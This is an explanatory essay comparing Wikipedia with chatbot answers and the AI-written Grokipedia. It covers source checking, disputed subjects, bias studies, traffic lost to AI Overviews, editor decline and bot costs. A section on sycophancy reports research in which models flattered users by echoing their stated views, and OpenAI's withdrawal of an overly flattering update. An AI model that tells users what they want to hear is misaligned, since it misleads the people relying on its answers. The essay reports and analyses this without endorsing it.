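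The rows count different things, so they can't be used to rank the channels. Many ChatGPT sessions have no sources to open because the user wanted help with an email or code, which lowers ChatGPT's figures. The share per session is higher than the share per message because a session can contain many messages. A Wikipedia reader may check nothing because they only glanced at the first line. It is reasonable to conclude that readers of both channels usually rely on the text without checking it, as most of Melumad and Yun's ChatGPT users did.

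In a 2026 survey of 27 countries and regions by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, 42% of people who get news from AI chatbots said they always or often click through to the original sources, according to Press Gazette. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives 4% from the same survey, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is lower because it is a share of everyone surveyed, and most of them do not use chatbots for news. The 42% is self-reported, and browsing records suggest it is too high. Among people who click through from chatbots, 44% said they wanted to verify facts, a much larger share than among those who click through from search engines or social media.

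Low rates of checking matter less for Wikipedia than for AI answers, because one reader's correction benefits later readers. If one view in 300 leads to a click on a reference, an article with 1,000 views a day gets about three reference clicks a day. An AI answer usually has a single reader, and if that reader has a 1% chance of opening a link, then for 99 answers in 100, nobody checks the sources.

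This advantage is smaller for articles with fewer readers. At the same rate, an article with ten views a month gets one click on a reference about every two and a half years, and that reader may not check the sentence that is wrong. False content on such a page, such as an invented god, can remain there for a decade.

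## How does each present disputed subjects?

Informed people disagree about how to describe many subjects accurately, including the capital of Israel. Israel's parliament and government sit in Jerusalem, and Israeli law names the city as the capital. Most countries don't recognize it as the capital and keep their embassies in or near Tel Aviv. Palestinians claim the eastern part of the city as the capital of their own state.

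### How Wikipedia editors settle a dispute

Under Wikipedia's neutrality rule, a view's coverage depends on its prominence in reliable sources, not on how many editors hold it. If standard reference works agree on something, an article can state it as fact. If a significant minority of experts disagrees, the article should describe their view and name some of the people who hold it. A view that almost nobody holds may get no mention except in an article about the view itself.

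Wikipedia editors also attribute contested claims to the people who make them. For example, Michigan Public (2025) reported that they describe a gesture Elon Musk made in January 2025 as one "which many viewed as resembling a Nazi salute". That wording describes a reaction, which is easy to verify, and leaves open what Musk meant.

Wikipedia editors who can't agree argue on the article's talk page. If that fails, they can open a request for comment, which invites other editors to join in, usually for about a month. Someone who took no part then decides which arguments best fit Wikipedia's policies, rather than simply counting votes.

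The dispute over Jerusalem went through nearly every stage that Wikipedia has:

1. The article is almost as old as Wikipedia. Some editors called Jerusalem the capital of Israel, others removed or qualified the phrase, and within a few years they were arguing about it on the talk page.
2. Both sides had good sources. One side pointed out that countries choose their own capitals and that many reference works list Jerusalem. The other cited a 1980 resolution of the United Nations Security Council that rejected Israel's law on the city, and the lack of embassies there.
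3. For some years the opening called Jerusalem the capital of Israel, "though not internationally recognized as such". Opponents objected that this still stated one side's claim as fact and only then qualified it.
4. In December 2012 the Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected editors that normally rules only on conduct, asked for a discussion whose result would bind everyone for three years.
5. A volunteer moderator helped the two sides prepare draft sentences and evidence, and in May 2013 they put the drafts to all editors.
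6. Uninvolved volunteers judged the outcome that summer. The new wording reported that Israel and the Palestinian Authority both claim the city, gave the basis of each claim, and added that neither is widely recognized internationally.

The three years ended in 2016, and the United States recognized Jerusalem as Israel's capital in 2017, but the sentence remained in much the same form years later. It lasted because it describes the disagreement, and both sides could accept that the disagreement exists. Someone who wants a one-word answer will find it unhelpful. Anyone who suspects that editors suppressed an argument can read the whole discussion in the talk page archives.

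### Is the result biased?

Conservatives have accused Wikipedia of bias for years, as has its co-founder, Larry Sanger. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes their complaints about how editors reach consensus and which sources they accept. Editors keep a public list that rates the reliability of about 880 frequently discussed sources. They have downgraded Fox News's political coverage, for instance, but consider most large newspapers reliable. If those newspapers lean left, an article that represents them faithfully will too. Sanger has proposed abolishing source blacklists and allowing competing articles on the same subject.

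Critics on the left are more concerned with who writes Wikipedia and whom it leaves out. The political scientists Brooke Ackerly and Kristin Michelitch argue that most editors are Western, young, white and male, and that similar people wrote many of Wikipedia's sources. About a fifth of the biographies in the English edition are of women. The missing article on Donna Strickland became a symbol of this complaint.

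Wikipedia's defenders give both groups much the same reply. They say that an article that follows published sources cannot be more balanced than those sources. They add that the source list also gives low ratings to left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats, and that volunteers have organized to write the missing biographies of women. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on editors judging sources fairly, which Sanger disputes. The Wikimedia Foundation instead stresses openness. One of its executives, Selena Deckelmann, told PolitiFact that Wikipedia's processes are "open to public review".

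Researchers have found some slant in Wikipedia, though not a great deal. In 2012 the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu published a study of about 28,000 articles on American politics, measuring how often each used phrases typical of Democratic or Republican members of Congress. The early articles leaned Democratic on average, and the lean shrank over the following decade. Most articles kept roughly the slant they started with, and the average moved because newer articles leaned the other way.

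In 2024 David Rozado, writing for the conservative Manhattan Institute, found a mild to moderate tendency in Wikipedia articles to associate public figures on the right with more negative sentiment than those on the left. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, cite his result among the evidence that Wikipedia's political articles are less neutral than the rest. Negative sentiment doesn't necessarily show bias, though, because an accurate account of a scandal also uses negative words.

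### The same dispute in a chatbot

A chatbot's answer can depend on how the question is worded. If asked for the capital of Israel, it will typically answer "Jerusalem" and perhaps add a sentence about recognition. If asked why the world refuses to accept Israel's capital, it will probably explain the refusal. If asked why anyone treats Jerusalem as Israel's capital, it may give the case against doing so. A good model corrects a loaded question, but how much correction is needed depends on the user. If asked, it can also set out both sides in more detail than Wikipedia's opening sentence does.

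Several things besides the training text shape a chatbot's answer before a user asks a question. The people who rate example answers reward certain ways of handling controversy, and some companies try to train for balance, as Anthropic says it does with Claude. The operator can also add written instructions, which users normally don't see, to every conversation. According to *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), a New York Times analysis found that Musk had manipulated the replies of Grok, his company's chatbot, case by case.

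According to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026), the main difference from Wikipedia is that an LLM chooses sources and resolves disagreements while it generates the text, and the reader sees only the finished version. If the LLM leaves out the 1980 resolution, readers have no talk page to check for objections.

#### How uniform the answers are

A chatbot's answers vary in wording, but their content may vary much less. In 2025 Dustin Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics connected with 12 countries. They worded the questions in 200 ways taken from real chats and measured how varied the factual claims in the answers were. Nearly all the models produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. Newer models gave a wider range than older ones, and larger models gave a narrower range than smaller ones. Letting a model search for documents widened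 the range, though more for some countries than for others.

They also found that the models' claims about a country matched the English Wikipedia better than the edition in the local language, so a reader in that country gets something closer to the English-language view of it. A web search offers more variety only to people who open several pages, and most people don't. Readers can at least compare Wikipedia's language editions, but these are less independent than they look. Wang and colleagues report that editors of smaller editions often consult the English article to decide what to include.

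#### Whether they bend toward the asker

AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer questions after reading a short description of the user, including the user's opinions. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models chose the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. Their answers to political questions also shifted toward the user's politics.

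Training is a plausible cause. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined the human ratings that developers use to train models and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched their own views. Developers now test for sycophancy and train against it, so the 2022 figures don't describe current models. But companies still want users to like the answers, so the pressure toward sycophancy remains. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much.

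People also influence AI answers through the questions they ask. In a 2024 study by Nikhil Sharma and colleagues, people who researched a debated issue with an LLM-based search tool asked more one-sided questions than people who used ordinary search. Their questions were even more one-sided when the LLM's answers agreed with their opinion. But in Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's study, chatbot users found about as many new arguments as search users did, so the effect seems to depend on the tool and the task. A Wikipedia article does not change to suit each reader, although readers can still skip the parts they dislike.

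### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with an AI author

A chatbot differs from Wikipedia in format and author, so it is hard to know which one affects how it treats a dispute. Grokipedia keeps Wikipedia's format, but Grok writes the articles. Musk's company xAI launched the site on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 entries. Musk had called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda". He said he delayed the launch "to do more work to purge out the propaganda", according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*.

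#### What Grok copied and what it rewrote

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of the launch version and compared it with Wikipedia. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. These were very close to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.90 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The rest averaged 0.77, and some of those were also copies. An article on an Indian power station, with no notice, repeated Wikipedia's typing error, "Commissioned on 1996". (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a branch of the Wikimedia Foundation but did this study independently.)

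Grok rewrote disputed subjects the most. Of 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia editors list as controversial, 93% had no notice, compared with 44% of all articles. Using Wikipedia's records, Hadad and colleagues also found that Grok was more likely to rewrite articles that had more references or whose editors had recently undone one another's changes more often. After accounting for both factors, they found that very popular pages were more likely to stay unchanged.

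Yasseri and Mohammadi compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia versions in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025). Grok had extensively rewritten 66% of the articles, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). That share is higher than Triedman and Mantzarlis's figures imply, probably because the most-edited articles include many controversial ones.

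The rewritten articles are longer than Wikipedia's. In the launch version, the median article without a notice was about 4.6 times as long, measured by its headings and outline. Later versions are shorter. The articles on politicians that Vlahos and colleagues collected fell from an average of about 15,500 words to about 6,500 by March 2026.

#### Sources

Triedman and Mantzarlis checked the citations against Wikipedia's own source list:

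| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Most citations on both sites go to sources that aren't on the list, and using it favors Wikipedia, whose editors wrote it. Ratings by outside experts still gave a similar result. Sites of very low quality made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times Wikipedia's share. Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times. It also cited academic sites much more often than Wikipedia did, and nearly twice as many sources overall.

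About 1,050 Grokipedia citations linked to users' conversations with Grok. One of these, cited for a sentence about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok ended its reply by calling some of the material speculative, but the sentence in Grokipedia did not include that warning. Grokipedia also relies more than Wikipedia on what people publish about themselves. A writer in Prospect found that 23 of the 98 citations in the Grokipedia article about him linked to his own website, compared with 3 of 29 in his Wikipedia article.

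#### Which way it leans

Grokipedia is more right-wing than Wikipedia in some ways but not others. Yasseri and Mohammadi found that both mostly cite left-leaning news outlets, and that Grokipedia shifted to the right mainly in articles on religion, history, literature and art. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (2026) reached a similar result from only six pairs of articles. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok usually kept an article's structure, such as who did what to whom, but changed the introduction more. Grokipedia's introductions for some American politicians, including Donald Trump and Marco Rubio, contained more praise and less about controversy. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that Grok gave controversies more space in articles on the British prime minister Keir Starmer and the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal.

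Vlahos and colleagues ran the largest test of political slant, on 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. They had four LLMs (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok itself) rate each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favor. They then compared the ratings with experts' scores of each politician's party.

The judges rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral, though the gap was smallest in Grok's ratings. On Grokipedia, politicians whose party was one standard deviation further right on economics got ratings 0.22 points more favorable. On Wikipedia, a party's economic position made no significant difference, but politicians whose party was one standard deviation more supportive of equality for gay and transgender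 people got ratings 0.08 points more favorable. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

Of the AI judges, DeepSeek rated 87% of all the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, and no people checked the ratings. The instructions defined neutrality using Wikipedia's policy, but when the researchers removed that definition for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings did not change. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the percentages. The result also comes from one encyclopedia whose owner had announced what he wanted changed, so another company's AI encyclopedia might lean in a different direction or hardly at all.

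#### Asking for a change

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. At first a decision took about three minutes, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026) in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. By early 2026, Grok was making more than three quarters of the suggestions itself, CJR reported, and accepting about two thirds of its own and 70% of people's. For example, it proposed adding a dispute with a Fox News host to the article on Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, then rejected the idea as "minor interpersonal conflict".

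On April 24, 2026, Grok stopped ruling on suggested edits to Grokipedia without any announcement. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages and found about 13,000 suggestions waiting, including requests to add SpaceX's stock market debut in June. The public log also listed many changes as rejected that Grok had accepted, after a mass rewrite in March. Grok was processing suggestions again by the end of September (CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026)). Wikipedia's editors can also be slow and stubborn, but someone who loses an argument there can see who made the decision and appeal to other people.

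#### The case for it

Musk argues that an AI can read far more than volunteers can, and can judge sources without relying on a list that editors drew up. The claim about coverage has some support. Triedman and Mantzarlis thought Grokipedia's article on the Canadian actress Ellen David was better than Wikipedia's, whose career section was one long sentence listing films. DiResta and Robertson found many thorough, well-structured articles on Grokipedia, and think an AI-assisted encyclopedia could work well, particularly with people involved.

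The journalist Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, makes the most detailed case that Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), he compares the two sites' articles about him. Wikipedia's has 700 words and no errors, but dwells on trivial events and contains no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's has 5,600 words and 32 errors, and a second Grokipedia article merges him with a baseball player of the same name. He still thinks that Grok is good at finding details in obscure places and can add balance, and that Wikipedia's overworked editors could use AI for this.

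New York Times reporter Charlie Savage also found accurate extra details in his own Grokipedia entry. But in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026) complains that the entry was full of false claims that Grok had added to present a conservative viewpoint. Balance created with false claims makes an article worse, and a reader who doesn't know the subject cannot easily tell it from the kind Adair wants.

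Grokipedia's text also reaches people who never visit the site. In March 2026 the marketing software company Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, according to DiResta and Robertson. Wikipedia had about 25 million, 70 times as many. Someone who asks a chatbot about a disputed subject may therefore get Grok's version, and will usually find that out only by looking at the links.

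## Do AI answers weaken the encyclopedia they draw on?

AI systems quote Wikipedia constantly. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the sources in the AI Overviews that Pew Research Center examined, and links to Wikipedia were somewhat more common there than among ordinary search results. Among the ten sources that ChatGPT cites most, Wikipedia gets 47.9% of the citations, according to research by the marketing firm Profound that Search Engine Journal reports. People at the Wikimedia Foundation and elsewhere worry that this could end badly for both sides, in a loop with five steps:

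1. AI developers train models on Wikipedia's text, and their systems fetch and quote its articles.
2. People get what they need from the AI answer and visit Wikipedia less.
3. Fewer people become editors or donors.
4. Articles go out of date, and errors stay in them longer.
5. AI answers that rely on those articles get worse.

For most of Wikipedia's history, Google helped sustain it by sending readers to its articles. Some of those readers became editors, and others donated after seeing the fundraising banners. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a paper that Wikimedia's Swiss chapter commissioned, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) point out that nobody negotiated this arrangement, so Wikimedia had no terms to invoke when the arrangement began to fail.

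### Are fewer people visiting?

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views from March to August were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Traffic that looked human had risen sharply in May 2025, mostly from Brazil. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* reports that this traffic came from bots posing as people. The Foundation recounted the 2025 months with better bot detection and found a decline instead of growth. If similar bots were counted as people in 2024, the real decline was smaller than 8%.

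The Wikimedia Foundation has since become more pessimistic. In its draft plan for the year to June 2027, it says that traffic from Google is in "structural decline" and that it must find readers in other ways.

Estimates over a longer period show a bigger fall. DataReportal's *Digital 2025*, using data from the analytics firm Similarweb, estimates that monthly visits to Wikipedia fell by 22.7%, or 1.16 billion, between March 2022 and March 2025. AI can't explain all of that drop, because the period began eight months before ChatGPT came out and two years before AI Overviews did, and 36 of the 50 information sites in the comparison lost traffic.

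The main rival explanation is social video. The Foundation blames both AI and social video, and Digital Watch's *Wikipedia faces traffic decline as AI and social video reshape online search* reports its view that younger people increasingly use video platforms instead of websites. In an essay in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper run by Wikipedia's volunteers, a contributor doubts that AI summaries are the main cause, arguing that younger users scroll instead of searching.

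Tarkowski and Valdelli report that search engines' share of Wikipedia's human traffic fell from 48% to 36% between 2022 and 2025, and that a 22% drop in visits from Google explains nearly all of the loss. These figures are not quite consistent, because if search visits had fallen 22% and other traffic had held steady, search's share would still have been about 42%. They also don't establish why visits from Google fell, since people who watch videos instead of searching also stop arriving from Google.

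### Isolating the effect of AI Overviews

To measure how AI Overviews affect visits to Wikipedia, researchers have to estimate how many people would have visited without them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, of the University of Washington, do this by comparing language editions. Google gave AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024 but did not bring them to Germany or France that year. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they match about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and about 530,000 with their French ones, and count each article's monthly visits from search engines from December 2023 to December 2024.

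The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose an English article had 1,000 monthly search visits before May 2024 and 900 afterward, while its German version went from 200 to 190, a 5% loss. The method assumes that the English article would also have lost 5% without AI Overviews, leaving it with 950 visits. It had 900, which is 5.3% fewer, and the method attributes that gap to AI Overviews.

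Across all the pairs, search visits to English articles were 5.45% lower than expected from the German comparison and 4.82% lower than expected from the French one. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

The method assumes that, without AI Overviews, search visits to the English and German articles would have changed by the same percentage. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could test this only indirectly. When they repeated the analysis as if AI Overviews had started in March 2024, they found no significant effect, which suggests that English had not already begun to fall behind. They also checked month by month and found that English had been gaining slightly on French before May. If that trend had continued, the loss would be 10% or 11%.

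They also calculated how much unexplained drift between the languages would overturn the result. It stays statistically clear if the drift in each month after April was at most 40% of the biggest monthly change before then (35% for French). They call this considerable robustness, but drift as large as the biggest earlier change could still overturn the result, and there were reasons to expect such drift in 2024. Germany hosted the European soccer championship in June and July, and Paris hosted the Olympics soon afterward. Both events probably sent German and French readers to Wikipedia, which would exaggerate the English loss. The American election in November would have hidden part of it.

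The estimated decline also depends on which language English is compared with. In a separate check, the researchers compared English with Japanese using data up to July 2024, just before Japan got AI Overviews. The average English article's search visits fell by 15%, from 5,836 a month to 4,947, while the average Japanese article's rose by 1.5%. School calendars may explain part of this larger gap, since American schools close by June and Japanese schools stay open until late July.

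On the other hand, the English edition has readers all over the world, many of whom had no AI Overviews for much of 2024, so the effect on American readers alone was presumably larger than 5%.

#### Why the first version reported 15%

The February 2026 version of the same paper put the loss at about 15%. The researchers changed several things between the two versions:

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
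|---|---|---|
| What they counted | All page views | Visits from search engines |
| Comparison languages | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Portuguese | German, French |
| English articles | 52,262, chosen from heavily viewed pages | About 500,000 (German) and 530,000 (French) |
| How they measured the change | Number of views | Percentage |
| Estimated loss | About 15% | 5.45% and 4.82% |

The conversion from view counts to percentages matters most. In the February data, average daily views per English article fell from 1,458 to 1,216, a loss of 242. In the four other languages, the average fell from about 153 to 133, a loss of about 21. The difference between these losses is about 221 views, or 15% of the original English average of 1,458.

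But 21 views is a lot for an article that has only 153. In percentages, the other languages lost about 13.5% of their views and English lost 16.6%, so English did only about 3.5% worse. The researchers got the same 3.5% in February from a proportional model they ran as a side check. They preferred absolute numbers because a publisher's income depends on how many visits it gets. That is a fair reason to care about the total, but the calculation assumes that a large edition and a small one would otherwise lose the same number of views.

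The February version also found the largest losses in articles on culture and the smallest in those on science and technology. That ranking is plausible because a short summary is more likely to satisfy someone who wants an actor's age than someone trying to understand a scientific concept. The estimated sizes of these losses have the same problem as the 15% figure.

#### How much of the decline this explains

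Tarkowski and Valdelli's figures suggest that search brings in between a third and a half of Wikipedia's human traffic. If so, 5% fewer search visits means roughly 2% fewer page views, and AI Overviews in their 2024 form account for only part of the 8% drop the Foundation reported a year later. Their effect has probably grown since, because Google now shows them to far more people. Agarwal and Sen's finding that overviews cut clicks by about 40% is compatible with these smaller figures, because it covers only searches that displayed an overview.

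Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of referrals (visits that arrive through a link on another site) as evidence. Google has also claimed that total clicks from search to websites held steady from one year to the next, according to EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*. Google did not publish the numbers behind this claim. Even if the total did hold steady, Wikipedia could still lose visits while forums and video sites gain them.

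A better argument for not worrying about lost visits is that Wikipedia sells no advertising and exists to spread knowledge, so a person who gets a correct date from an AI Overview has still benefited from the volunteers' work. In *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, Villa (2026) tracks a decline in page views across 5,000 articles in eight languages but warns that they are not the only measure of Wikipedia's impact. However, people who don't visit Wikipedia can't fix its errors or see its requests for money.

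#### Chatbots

The evidence that chatbots take readers from Wikipedia is weaker. Liang Lyu and colleagues at MIT had GPT-3.5 write about the subjects of Wikipedia articles and measured how closely its text resembled each article. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, recently created popular articles that resembled the model's text lost more views and edits than those that did not, as one would expect if people skip an article when a chatbot can give them much the same information. The effect was not clear for older articles.

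The King's College London study of 12 language editions found no fall in page views, visitors, edits or editors up to early 2024. Views rose, but by less in the six languages whose speakers had access to ChatGPT, and the researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have held back growth there. But the languages without access may have been growing faster anyway, because more of their speakers were still coming online. Both studies cover a time when ChatGPT could not routinely search the web and had far fewer users than it does now.

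### Are fewer people editing?

"With fewer visits to Wikipedia, fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content," the Foundation warned in 2025, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports. In its draft plan, the Foundation estimates that about 1.5 billion people read its sites each month. About 273,000 people edit, or 0.02% of readers, and 7.7 million donate, or 0.5%. (The reader figure really counts devices, and the donor figure covers a whole year.)

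If the number of editors fell in proportion to page views, an 8% decline would mean about 22,000 fewer editors. The real loss is probably smaller, because AI answers mostly replace visits by people who want a single fact and are unlikely to start editing. But almost every editor was once a casual reader, and some started editing because they noticed a mistake.

Losing an audience can also discourage existing editors. In a 2011 paper, Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu studied what happened when the authorities in mainland China blocked the Chinese Wikipedia in October 2005. Contributors in places such as Taiwan and Hong Kong could still edit, but they cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, seemingly because fewer people would read their work. The block suddenly removed most of the audience and many fellow editors, so the study does not show how people respond to losing a few percent of readers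 a year.

Most of the decline in editing came long before AI answers. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analyzed edits by registered users of the English Wikipedia from January 2001 to July 2025, excluding the bots they could identify. By their count, editing peaked around 2007, and since then the number of people who edit articles in a given month has fallen by 69% and the number of edits by 55%. In most parts of the site, the most active 1% of editors do a growing share of the work.

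Reeves and colleagues also looked for a change after ChatGPT's release by comparing edits to articles with edits to talk pages, policy pages and policy discussions. Relative to articles, edits to policy pages dropped by 22% and edits to policy discussions by 25%, but they found no lasting change in trend.

Even the initial drop is doubtful. The model used to estimate it gives each kind of page its own starting level but applies the same time trend to all of them. Editing of policy pages had been falling relative to article editing for years, so a gradual decline could look like a sudden drop. Because article editing is the baseline, the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT reduced article editing, the part of the loop that matters most.

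Something like the feared loop has happened at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to it. But people use Stack Overflow to ask a question and wait for an answer, and a chatbot can replace that. Most Wikipedia editors are not waiting for an answer, so they have less reason to leave.

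### AI-written text in the encyclopedia

Editors also have to deal with articles that AI wrote. In 2024 Creston Brooks and colleagues at Princeton used detection software to look for them. They set it to flag no more than 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5, and it flagged more than 5% of English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. The flagged articles were often poor, and many promoted a business or a point of view. The software can miss AI-written articles and flag human-written ones, so the true share could be higher or lower.

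The difficulty is that writing has become much faster while checking has not. A chatbot writes a plausible article with 20 references in a minute, and a volunteer may need an hour to find out that some of the references do not exist. English Wikipedia's editors have responded in stages:

- **Cleanup:** In late 2023 volunteers formed a group to find and repair AI-written text, and they maintain a public list of its typical signs.
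- **Fast deletion:** In August 2025 editors agreed that administrators could delete some AI-written pages at once, without the usual week of discussion. This applies to pages with clear signs that nobody checked them, such as a sentence in which the chatbot addresses its user, or references to works that do not exist.
- **The ban:** In March 2026 editors banned most LLM-written article text altogether.

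The ban is hard to enforce. An editor who removes the obvious traces of AI use and checks that the references exist will rarely get caught. The rule also warns against punishing people for their style alone, since some people naturally write like chatbots. It mainly gives volunteers grounds to remove bad text without arguing over each sentence.

AI may also keep some newcomers from becoming useful editors. If a newcomer's first contribution is a chatbot's draft, it may now be deleted within hours. Reeves and colleagues cite research suggesting that LLMs make it easier to start editing but also raise the standard others expect of new editors.

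### What the bots cost, and who pays

Bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to Pew Research Center, nearly half as many views as people make in an average year. Bots are also more expensive to serve than people. People mostly read popular articles, so Wikimedia keeps copies of those on servers close to them. Bots that collect training data go through everything, including pages nobody has opened for months, which Wikimedia has to send from its main data centers. In April 2025, Wikimedia estimated that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic.

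The bandwidth Wikimedia used for pictures and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because bots were collecting images for AI training. This left less room for surges in human traffic. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people streamed a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

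AI agents, which browse the web on a user's instructions, are a newer burden. Qué!'s *Wikipedia denuncia el ataque de agentes de IA a sus servidores* (2026) reports that the Foundation complained of an attack on its servers by such agents in May 2026.

Websites used to tolerate Google's bots because Google sent visitors in return. According to web-wide data from the internet company Cloudflare, which Tarkowski and Valdelli cite, Google fetched two pages for every visitor it sent to a publisher in 2020 and 18 by mid-2025.

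The New York Times reports that the Foundation now slows down some scrapers and charges large users such as Google and Meta. It sells them access through Wikimedia Enterprise, a service it launched in 2021 with Google as the first paying customer. In January 2026 it announced that Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were also partners. These companies pay for a fast, reliable feed of articles and changes, not for the text itself. Wikipedia's license lets anyone copy the text for free, even for profit, so companies can still scrape the site instead. In the year to June 2024, before most of these announcements, Enterprise brought in only about 2% of the Foundation's revenue. Most of the rest came from donations.

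Wikipedia's license requires anyone who reuses its text to give credit. It is much less clear how this applies to a model that was trained on millions of articles and writes a sentence based on many of them. The Wikimedia Foundation said in 2025 that it was developing a framework to guide AI companies and others on how to credit Wikipedia. It also asked them to send more people back to the site.

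Credit alone won't restore the lost visits, because so few people click the links inside AI Overviews, but it may help Wikipedia raise money. The Foundation estimates that about 5 billion people use Wikipedia's content in some form, but that only 3.3 billion have heard of Wikipedia. People are unlikely to donate to a site if they don't know that their answers come from it.

Tarkowski and Valdelli think this is too little. They want the Wikimedia movement to work with public AI developers so that by 2030 it runs its own AI tools for accessing the encyclopedia. They oppose both closing off the content and simply leaving it open, and warn that Wikipedia could otherwise become a "dark commons" that people use without seeing it. The Foundation has already tried one AI feature, Simple Article Summaries, but paused it when editors objected.

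Other publishers are asking governments for help. In September 2025 an American judge, Amit Mehta, declined to order Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI products, saying that no publisher had testified. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that Agarwal and Sen's experiment now provides that evidence, and that regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil and India can still use it. A right to opt out would help newspapers more than Wikipedia, which already lets everyone reuse its work.

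### Have AI answers become worse?

Nobody has shown that AI answers have weakened Wikipedia. Wikipedia lost readers in 2025, but AI answers had fewer significant problems in the BBC's test that year than in its earlier one, and newer models answer more difficult questions correctly than older ones did. These improvements come mostly from better models and better search, which could hide some damage from weaker sources, so they don't prove that AI answers do Wikipedia no harm.

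AI answers can also be wrong when Wikipedia is right, as Copilot's answer about the pope was. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports a study in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. The study covers one period, so it can't show a trend. It also measures how faithfully the AI used its sources, whereas the loop is about whether the sources themselves decline.

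Language models can deteriorate when they are trained on other models' output, a problem researchers call model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models held up well if each generation's text was added to the original text instead of replacing it. AI developers are closer to this second case, because they can keep old copies of Wikipedia from before anyone used a chatbot to write it.

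A more realistic danger is damage to the articles that AI systems fetch when they answer questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that LLMs have influenced 1% to 2% of the text in some categories of Wikipedia articles. They also gave models Wikipedia passages to help them answer questions, and the models tended to do worse when an LLM had rewritten the passages first. AI answers already draw on Grokipedia, a large body of machine-written text.

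Old copies of Wikipedia also don't cover anything that has happened since. If volunteers stop updating the article on a small town, a chatbot may keep naming a mayor who left office years ago, or take the name from a worse source. The harm would probably appear first in subjects with few editors and little news coverage, but the tests that show AI improving mostly use well-documented ones.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan do not measure whether Wikipedia's loss of readers and editors later makes AI answers less accurate. A direct test would follow subjects whose articles lost many readers and editors, and check whether AI answers on them became less accurate than answers on similar subjects whose articles kept theirs. Wikipedia's page-view counts and revision histories are public, but researchers would also need the answers that AI systems gave to the same questions year after year, and no public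 archive of those exists.
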